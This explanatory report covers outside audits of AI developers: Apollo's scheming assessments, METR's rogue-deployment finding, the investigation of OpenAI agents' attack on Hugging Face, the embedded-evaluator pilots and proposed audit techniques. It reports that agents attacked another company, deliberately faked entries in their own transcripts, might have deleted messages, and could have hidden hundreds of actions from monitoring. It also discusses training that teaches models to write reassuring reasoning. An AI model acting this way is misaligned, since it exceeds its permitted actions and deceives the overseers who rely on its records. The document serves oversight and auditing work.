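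Someone who tests only the final model has no reason to suspect a problem. Apollo Research therefore proposes that outsiders test versions from different points in training, inspect the training data, and review the developer's record of what it changed and why. That record would show how often the developer had responded to worrying reasoning by training the model to write something more reassuring.

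An evaluator could do some of this remotely. AL1 already includes access to versions of the model from during training. The developer could also run the evaluator's tests itself and send back the results, or search its training data for examples of bad behaviour following her instructions. These methods protect the data, but she can't tell whether anything is missing. Apollo Research prefers to let evaluators use the earlier versions directly so that they can follow up on anything odd.

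Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also concedes that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access, because no one has seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. And since it plans to do the proposed assessments itself, it would benefit if they became standard. Still, an outsider who sees the history of a model's training has more evidence than one who sees only the finished model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot inside OpenAI in which Apollo will examine both training and internal use.

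### Why developers limit access

Security is one good reason for developers to be careful about what they share with outsiders, and Illinois lets them restrict an auditor's notes on those grounds. Someone could do harm with a version of the model that has its safeguards removed, or with a list of attacks that still get past its filters.

Developers also want to protect their intellectual property. Log-probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and design. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as an improvement to the training method. A developer can keep bulk data on its own computers and limit how much leaves them. But an evaluator who learns a short secret will still know it when she tests a competitor's model, so the developer has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements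 to protect it.

Access costs money as well. Someone has to set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise the evaluator, and a longer test may delay the model's release. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, adds that outside assessments can't replace a company's internal processes, because the company's teams know their systems deeply. That is probably true, but the Forum also says that outsiders can bring independence and expertise that internal teams lack, so the teams' knowledge is a weak argument for keeping outsiders out.

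Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. If evaluators work through an API, for example, the model never leaves the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable. Apollo Research notes that financial auditors already see confidential information and that chip factories handle competing customers' designs.

Concerns about security and intellectual property are good reasons not to send an evaluator a list of unfixed weaknesses, but they don't explain why an evaluator who already has access should get four days with a model rather than 20, since she could leak what she learns either way. Tests are short mostly because of cost and release dates. Apollo Research says that assessments of training needn't delay a release because they can run alongside the training, though they would still take up staff time.

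### Six claims a developer might make

Remote evidence supports some safety claims much better than others. In the table, the evaluator works off site, and the developer shares some documents and gives her access to earlier versions of the model. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Claim | What a remote evaluator can verify | What she must take on trust |
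|---|---|---|
| The public model refuses a harmful request | Whether it refuses from an ordinary account, in all the wordings she tries | That no other wording works, and that the safeguards won't weaken later |
| A capability score is correct | Whether she gets a similar score on the same questions and on new ones | That she has the version the developer tested, with the same settings |
| Model weights are secure | Whether the developer has sensible policies, and what any outside security tests found | That the protections cover every copy, and that nobody has already stolen one |
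| Internal use is monitored | Whether the monitoring software flags examples she supplies, and how staff handled the alerts she sees | That the software covers all internal use, and that staff deal with the other alerts |
| Training did not reward bad behaviour | How the earlier versions she receives behave, and what is in the data she sees | That the developer didn't leave out the worst versions or data |
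| All incidents were disclosed | Whether the developer's list includes the incidents she knows about from other sources | That there were no others |

An outside auditor can do most to check the claims for which she can produce her own evidence. If a developer reports that a model answered 80% of a set of questions correctly and she gets 60%, the gap needs explaining, even if the cause turns out to be different settings.

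The security of a model's weights is much harder to check. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade what companies spend on protecting them, because companies rarely disclose it. Testing the model doesn't help either, because its answers stay the same after someone copies the weights. If a stolen copy appeared online, outsiders would know that the protections had failed, but a careful thief would keep it private.

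The claims about internal use and training matter because outsiders may learn little about either from the public model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that, to continue safely, developers must be able to say confidently that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that models never tried to do so during internal use. Showing that models never tried requires complete records, so a sample of logs isn't enough unless the evaluator can also check that none are missing.

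Incidents can leave evidence outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, could examine its own systems after the breach. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face case just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and OpenAI may dispute the number or what counts as an incident, but nobody could have reached such a figure by testing the public model.

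An evaluator can roughly estimate what share of its incidents a developer discloses. Suppose she learns of ten incidents from victims, journalists and court documents, and the developer had already disclosed six of them. That suggests the developer discloses about 60% of the incidents that outsiders can discover. The share could be much lower for incidents confined to its own computers, where its employees may be the only witnesses.

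## What do evaluators admitted to an AI company still take on its word?

In 2026 several developers gave outside evaluators some access to their staff, internal records or both. Evaluators at OpenAI have described their terms of access in enough detail to show what they could check and what they had to accept on the company's word.

### What METR could test for itself

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular AI models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three involved no company and covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen that anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission to study them.

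In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and how these companies use AI internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to confidential information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

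METR could check part of this conclusion by testing the models on difficult tasks. Whether anyone would notice a rogue deployment also depends on how many agents a company runs, what they are allowed to do and how closely it watches them. An outsider has to get those facts from the company, so METR was sensible to say "plausibly".

METR also reviews risk assessments that developers write about themselves. The company chooses which risks to discuss and which evidence to cite. A reviewer can find a bad argument in the text, but she needs the incident records to check a claim that no serious incidents occurred. METR's proposal for future assessments includes analysing incidents and investigating whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour.

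### Six days at OpenAI

The best account of what evaluators can learn inside a developer is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis.

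The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part and how the agents reasoned. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident.

OpenAI also set the dates for the outside investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that the investigation concentrated on a single week of the two-month incident. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period in less depth, but Wijk and colleagues didn't see it before publication or check its claims.

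The investigators worked from a set of transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the messages and files that agents had left for one another. OpenAI added to both sets of records during the first visit, which was supposed to be the only one. It later invited the investigators back twice and supplied about a thousand more transcripts for the last visit.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries in the message records | How complete the evidence was |
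|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity in the message records |

The investigators noticed the gap in the transcripts by comparing them with the messages. They drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of those to a transcript of the agent that wrote the message. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then got the figure of about 30% from a larger sample.

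The payroll auditor does the same thing when she compares the list of employees who have left with the company's bank statements. OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which is a reasonable way to start, but the investigators could have read all of them without learning that most of the activity was missing.

The check is weaker than comparing a company's accounts with statements obtained directly from its bank, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. If agents had communicated somewhere that neither covered, comparing them might not have revealed it. Wijk and colleagues did find some communication outside the main message records, but believed it was a small minority. They also looked for signs that agents had deleted messages, and thought deletion was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

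Some evidence came from outside OpenAI. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face analysed its own systems and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI couldn't choose which of those actions Hugging Face recorded. But Hugging Face could record only what reached its systems, so its analysis is little help in finding out what the agents did elsewhere.

### Asking OpenAI's model to read OpenAI's records

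Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many contained millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose the average transcript was only one million tokens long. Together they would contain about a billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, so in six days the three investigators could have read

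3 × 6 × 120,000 = 2.16 million words

or about 0.2% of the total.

They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that some of the agents in the incident had also been running. The reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and sometimes wrong. One missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

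The model also tended to accept the explanations of the agents it was studying. Wijk called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. Greenblatt said in a post quoted by Mother Jones that the model's outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

The investigators checked what they could by hand, but spot checks are likely to miss rare events. Suppose three of the 1,300 transcripts contained something far worse than the rest, and the AI missed all three. If the investigators read 20 transcripts at random, they would have less than a 5% chance of opening any of the three.

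An evaluator could depend less on OpenAI by running another developer's model on site and comparing the two models' answers, though both models might still accept claims too readily. Wijk and colleagues say that without AI help, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

### What the investigators had to accept

OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of redaction, but they couldn't retrieve the originals because they had no direct access to the company's infrastructure. They also couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

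The agents were another source of false evidence. They had deliberately faked some entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot, and a company can't be blamed for handing over a record that its agents altered without its knowledge. Still, even an unredacted transcript may be inaccurate.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, while the public one could include only 30. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That helps because readers then know that the investigators saw the missing evidence and didn't think it changed the result.

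The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they said this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

### A patch nobody outside has checked

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside OpenAI testing the company's system for monitoring its agents. Both had already started when the Hugging Face investigation began. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the computers OpenAI issued them never left the building.

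They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Evaluators probably could not have learned this from a policy document. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

A certification body has the same problem when a company sends evidence that it has corrected a major nonconformity. The evaluators could repeat the attack that worked in July if OpenAI let them back in.

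The public learned less from this exercise than from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and on 22 October the evaluators published a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. They could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, but said they expected more transparency in future.

### Four pilots with different terms

The November pilots give some evaluators more time and access to earlier stages of development. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described outside assessments as tests that confirm or add evidence to claims about its models' critical capabilities and safeguards. A year later, the company invited evaluators to look for failures it might not have anticipated.

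OpenAI made separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal calculations of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms. The newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo's terms and OpenAI's description of each pilot, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's access from TechCrunch. A dash in the table marks a point that these accounts and the press coverage don't settle.

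| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Models and records | Selected released and unreleased models, versions from training, code, training data, and records of flagged behaviour | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "A handful" of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Internal calculations of models, including during training |
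| Access to OpenAI's staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | — | Researchers who can provide context | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | — | — | OpenAI approves each person | — |
| Payment | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | — |
| Redaction | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
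| Publication | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions | — | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |

The run METR studies uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI has promised to let it test versions of the model as well as read records. That makes METR less dependent on tests OpenAI has already done. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

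Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators.

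Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the data is unfavourable. This rule is good but hard to enforce. If OpenAI withholds a file and says it contains a training secret, Apollo may need to read the file to know whether that was the real reason.

Goodfire's pilot may be the least useful to outsiders, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. That can make models safer without giving the public much evidence about them. Thezvi compares the pilot to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Given that refusal, Goodfire isn't obviously desperate to please OpenAI.

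### What an evaluator learns but can't publish

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company's monitoring software stopped working for a week in October. Under the agreement, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If Apollo found a week missing from the monitoring records, it could publish the finding without the attestation. But if the records were missing for some other reason, or OpenAI had already deleted them, Apollo might have only the engineer's word.

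There is a decent case for requiring more evidence, since the engineer could be mistaken and financial auditors also need more than an employee's answer. But OpenAI controls much of the evidence that Apollo would use to confirm what the engineer said. If the company declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that a question remains, but they might not know that an engineer had answered it.

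The attestation would be another company statement. If OpenAI attests that the software failed for two days rather than seven, Apollo still has to decide whether to believe it.

Transluce faces a different restriction, in that it can't publish results on any model that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose a released model deceives its testers in 2% of trials and an internal-only model does so in 20%. Transluce could publish the first figure but not the second. The complete report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company would see both figures.

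OpenAI may reasonably want to keep the details of an unreleased model from its competitors. But the rule covers the models that outsiders can't test, so a customer who reads only the public report should not treat the lack of information about them as a good sign.

### The September pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems. Two months later, many AI safety researchers complained that the pilots fell well short of that promise.

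Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees can show evaluators what they are missing. An evaluator who has never heard of a system is unlikely to ask for its records, but an employee might mention it in passing.

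Mother Jones objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Thezvi noted that none of the pilots directly assesses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Illinois will require auditors to check something close to this from 2028.

Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that before he left, he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" because Altman had already promised the access in public.

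OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House Accord.

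The critics are right about the September promise. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of standards doesn't explain the difference, because there were no standards in September either.

Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were reasonable as a first step. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI provides that access, it will move closer to the pledge, though Transluce says the two organizations haven't settled the details.

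### Three researchers and their contact with evaluators

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

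Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

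Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers wrote in their open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang thought the firings showed remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

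OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It declined to discuss the case further because it generally keeps employment matters private.

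These accounts don't establish who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, and the researchers have not shown that OpenAI's explanation was a pretext. METR presumably knows what Korbak sent it, but may not know what OpenAI's policies allowed him to send. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to cut ties with METR, but it didn't, and METR was one of the four organisations it chose in November.

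The firings could still make evaluators' evidence worse, even if OpenAI had good reason for them. Suppose five employees know about a fault, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that she hears about it is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

or about 83%. If nervousness lowers each employee's chance to 5%, hers falls to about 23%. The evaluator might have the same access to documents as before and never notice that people had become less talkative.

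A written list of what employees may discuss could help by protecting those who follow it. Apollo's list of approved employees provides some of that protection, but it also makes clear to everyone else that OpenAI expects to join any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a fault in how the company is managed may not want OpenAI in the conversation.

### Anthropic and the other developers

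Anthropic promised employee-level access before OpenAI did, and chose Accenture, a consulting firm it already did business with, to provide evaluators. METR has also assessed Anthropic, and on 5 November it published a report on how much AI was accelerating the company's research. NPR reports that the findings worried some people in the field, who fear that companies are getting closer to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously.

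Outsiders can't tell how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's research by testing a released version of the model. They might find that it writes good code, but they can't see whether Anthropic's researchers use its code, how often they have to fix it, or how long the same work used to take. An evaluator inside the company could compare a sample of finished projects with the company's records of how its staff did them, and ask those staff what the records miss. She would still depend on Anthropic to tell her about projects that its researchers abandoned and didn't record.

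Google and Meta allowed METR to study their internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, and METR says xAI has also given it access and free use of models. These arrangements help, but access to a model is different from being able to talk in person with the people who trained it. Because METR studies models from several companies, a misunderstanding about how developers monitor agents could also affect its conclusions about more than one of them.

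### The dependence that remains

Embedding does most to reduce an evaluator's dependence on the company's own tests and summaries. She can test an unreleased model herself, read raw transcripts rather than a chart, and follow up on an odd answer the same day. She is also more likely to notice that records are missing, as Wijk and colleagues did when the messages and transcripts didn't match.

An evaluator admitted to an AI company still depends on it to produce many of the records she uses. OpenAI also decides which models and systems she may examine, and can often decide which people she meets. Wijk and colleagues had a gap in their transcripts, which they could have filled without asking only if they had a right to get records directly from the company's systems. Instead, OpenAI had to agree to collect more, and for a few days in August it had chosen not to.

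Readers of the final report depend on the company even more than the evaluator does. She may have seen 100 excerpts when readers can see only 30, or tested an internal model whose results she can't publish. Readers can't ask to see the rest, so they need her to say at least what the company refused, what it redacted and whether either would have changed her conclusions.

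## What would make audits less dependent on the company's evidence?

An outside auditor has to rely on the company for some records, but she can make it harder for the company to choose, alter or withhold them unnoticed. How much harder depends partly on how long the audit lasts, what she can access and which assumptions she accepts.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit would know how much to rely on it. Each level gives auditors the access from the level below, plus more.

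At AAL-1, or "limited assurance", an auditor examines one AI system, usually over a few weeks or months. She sends requests to several versions of the model, reads its written reasoning and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. She also interviews a few key staff. For much of the rest, such as how the developer trained the model, she largely accepts the company's written statements. She can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but she can't rule out deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice in January 2026.

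An AAL-2 ("moderate assurance") audit takes at least months and covers the company's wider practices as well as its main systems. The auditor reads samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and accounts of how the company uses its computing power. She repeats some of the company's tests and bases her conclusions mostly on evidence she has gathered directly. These checks should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. But she still assumes that the parts she sampled resemble the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving her, so she could miss a secret training run.

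At AAL-3, "high assurance", the lead auditor stays for several years. She can examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety and security throughout, while automated tools monitor the models for changes. She should catch most concealment, including any major undisclosed training run, if computing power is accounted for well enough. She has to assume that the monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, so a company that tampered with the tools might still fool her.

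At AAL-4, "very high assurance", auditors assume that the company will try to cheat. Several separately chosen teams work independently, inspect buildings at short notice and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think this could detect even fairly small hidden training runs, and might be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. It could still miss a completely new method of evasion.

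| Level | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 per audit | Already |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more per audit | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the last two dates assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a $5 million audit would cost 0.025% of revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

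The pilots at OpenAI don't clearly match any one level on the scale. Apollo Research's four months would be long enough for AAL-2. But AAL-2 also calls for interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo meets.

### Minimum conditions for evaluators

Access is of limited use if an evaluator could lose income by reporting what she finds. AEF-1, the voluntary standard Transluce will use to describe its working conditions at OpenAI, sets minimum terms for outside evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, it rules out payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They also cite AEF-1 to support letting evaluators choose their own methods, so that a developer can't limit them to checking tests the developer has picked.

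AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the group that publishes AEF-1, sets terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. Over 100 people signed it. It says developers should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them. Accenture might not qualify, given its other business with Anthropic. The letter also asks developers to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Readers could then see disagreements that a single agreed conclusion would leave out.

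The evaluators are largely writing their own rules. NPR describes the AI Evaluator Forum as an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz, who is also head of governance at Transluce. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and AEF-1 lets donors who fund evaluators hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works for the developer and, during the evaluation, offers him a job at four times his salary.

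A longer disclosure form could probably fix most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's other objection is harder to answer, because AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence an evaluator. Even if an evaluator discloses that she hopes to be invited back, she still has a reason to please the developer. Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator would reduce that influence more than another disclosure rule would.

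### Keeping the model safe from its evaluators

Developers' worries about security are sometimes justified. In 2023 Meta sent its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers without technical limits on copying it, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this case. The report was written for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew on 39 experts, with support from Google. Its main tool is a matrix that rates each combination of access type and security risk as low, medium or high.

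An evaluator who can only send requests poses a medium risk of model theft, because someone could train an imitation on thousands of the answers. Access to read the model's internals raises that risk to high. Permission to alter the internals is the most dangerous access overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user. Like the certification bodies' limits on remote auditing, these ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and want them refined using evidence from real incidents.

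The report then matches each risk with controls:

| Developer's concern | Proposed controls |
|---|---|
| The evaluator copies the model | A secure enclave, meaning a sealed-off computing environment, with no way to export files |
| She learns how to build a similar model | Access only to what her task requires, and a ban on using the answers to train an imitation |
| Someone steals her login | Hardware security keys, and a security check on her organisation before it gets access |
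| Her account stays open afterwards | Credentials that expire automatically |
| She leaks something by accident | Security training, and a duty to report incidents |

These controls make security a weaker excuse for refusing to show evaluators a model's weights. A developer that still refuses has to explain which risk it fears and why an enclave wouldn't address it. With LLaMA, an enclave could have let the researchers study the model without taking a copy.

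But some of the controls also give the developer more power over the evidence. Hurel and colleagues propose that someone log and review the evaluator's sessions, which could reveal her secret test questions to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want the developer to be unable to observe or influence the tests. An independent custodian could keep the logs and open them only after a suspected leak. Limiting an evaluator's access to what her task requires causes a similar problem, because she may discover halfway through that she requested the wrong access.

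### Samples the auditor chooses

An auditor who chooses her own sample can catch selective reporting. Suppose a developer ran 40 safety tests and reported the ten it liked best. If an auditor has the list of all 40 and draws five at random, the chance that she draws only reported tests is

(10/40) × (9/39) × (8/38) × (7/37) × (6/36) ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,600. She can then read the results of the others and run those tests again.

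Random sampling takes fairly little work, though staff have to retrieve the records, and some may contain trade secrets. It has already been used on an AI developer: the investigators of the Hugging Face breach drew 100 random messages from OpenAI's records. But as in the payroll company's audit, the sample is only as reliable as the list the auditor draws it from.

### Records fixed in advance

A developer that knows an auditor is coming could rewrite its records first. Cryptographic commitments can expose this. They rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files that give the same string under the hash functions in common use. In SHA-256, a widely used hash function, changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the string from 2cf24dba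 to 185f8db3.

Suppose a developer keeps a daily log of its safety tests and the auditor comes in June. The method works like this:

1. Every evening, the developer adds a long random number to the day's log and calculates the hash of the two together. The random number prevents an outsider from guessing what the log says and checking the guess against the hash.
2. The developer sends the hash to the auditor, who records when it arrived. She can't work out the log from the hash, so the developer gives away no secrets.
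3. In June, the auditor picks a date, such as 14 January, and asks for that day's log and random number.
4. She calculates the hash herself. If it matches the one she received in January, the log hasn't changed since. If it doesn't match, either the log or the random number has changed, and the developer has to explain why.

The auditor doesn't need to read the whole log. The developer can hash every entry separately, combine the results in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one string is left. It sends only this last string. To prove later that a particular entry was in the log, it supplies the entry, its random number and one neighbouring string from each round. Each round halves the number of strings, so for a log of a million entries the auditor needs about

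log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20

strings, and the other 999,999 entries can stay confidential.

A match shows that nobody altered the log after the developer sent the hash, but the log may already have been false or incomplete. If an employee enters a failed test as a pass on 14 January, or leaves it out, the false log will still match in June. The agents in the Hugging Face incident faked entries in some of their own transcripts, and a commitment would have preserved the fakes.

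Frequent commitments still help, because they leave less time to invent a convincing story. A developer that commits every evening has to decide what to hide before it knows which day the auditor will pick or what she will ask about. It could keep two logs and send two auditors different hashes, so everyone needs to see the same hash for each day.

Calculating hashes takes very little computation. Keeping every log unchanged is harder, especially if the developer later has to delete somebody's personal data. Brundage and colleagues include cryptographic records in AAL-3 and AAL-4, but their use in audits of AI developers is still a proposal.

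### Hardware that signs what it ran

A developer could let an auditor test a well-behaved model while giving its customers or staff a different one. The auditor could detect this with hardware attestation, in which processors sign a statement of what they have loaded.

The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each processor. When the processor loads a model, it calculates the model's hash and signs it with the key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can practically forge one without the secret key. If the processor used in the auditor's test and one that serves customers sign the same hash, both loaded the same model.

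Signed records could also help reveal work that the developer never mentioned. Suppose it owns 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

If the signed records account for 6.9 million, the auditor can ask about the other 300,000. Idle and broken chips may explain them, but so might a small secret training run. She wouldn't learn about chips missing from the inventory, such as any the developer rents abroad.

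With this method, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume nobody has extracted the key. That is why AAL-4 includes taking chips apart. A signature also doesn't show whether the model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

Brundage and colleagues report that some of the technology has been tried with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. PySyft, software from OpenMined, ran in Nvidia secure enclaves so that both sides could protect their information. The trials covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Signing everything a developer runs is still a proposal and would probably be expensive. At AAL-2, an auditor would instead compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested model and the deployed one, which is cheaper.

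### Staff who can speak safely

Employees may know things that the company's records don't contain. For example, an engineer may know that her team runs experiments on machines the monitoring software doesn't cover, which auditors couldn't learn from any sample of the monitoring logs. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees to report such things. At AAL-4, they add bounties for staff who reveal theft or unaccounted-for computing power.

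A bounty might have to be large. Suppose the engineer's job and shares are worth $3 million to her, and she thinks a report carries a 30% chance of losing them. Her expected loss is $900,000. If she also thinks there is only a 50% chance that the auditor will confirm her report and pay, the bounty has to exceed

$900,000 / 0.5 = $1.8 million

before she comes out ahead. Many people would report a serious danger for much less, or for nothing. But a bounty that size could also attract exaggerated reports, so the auditor needs a way to check them.

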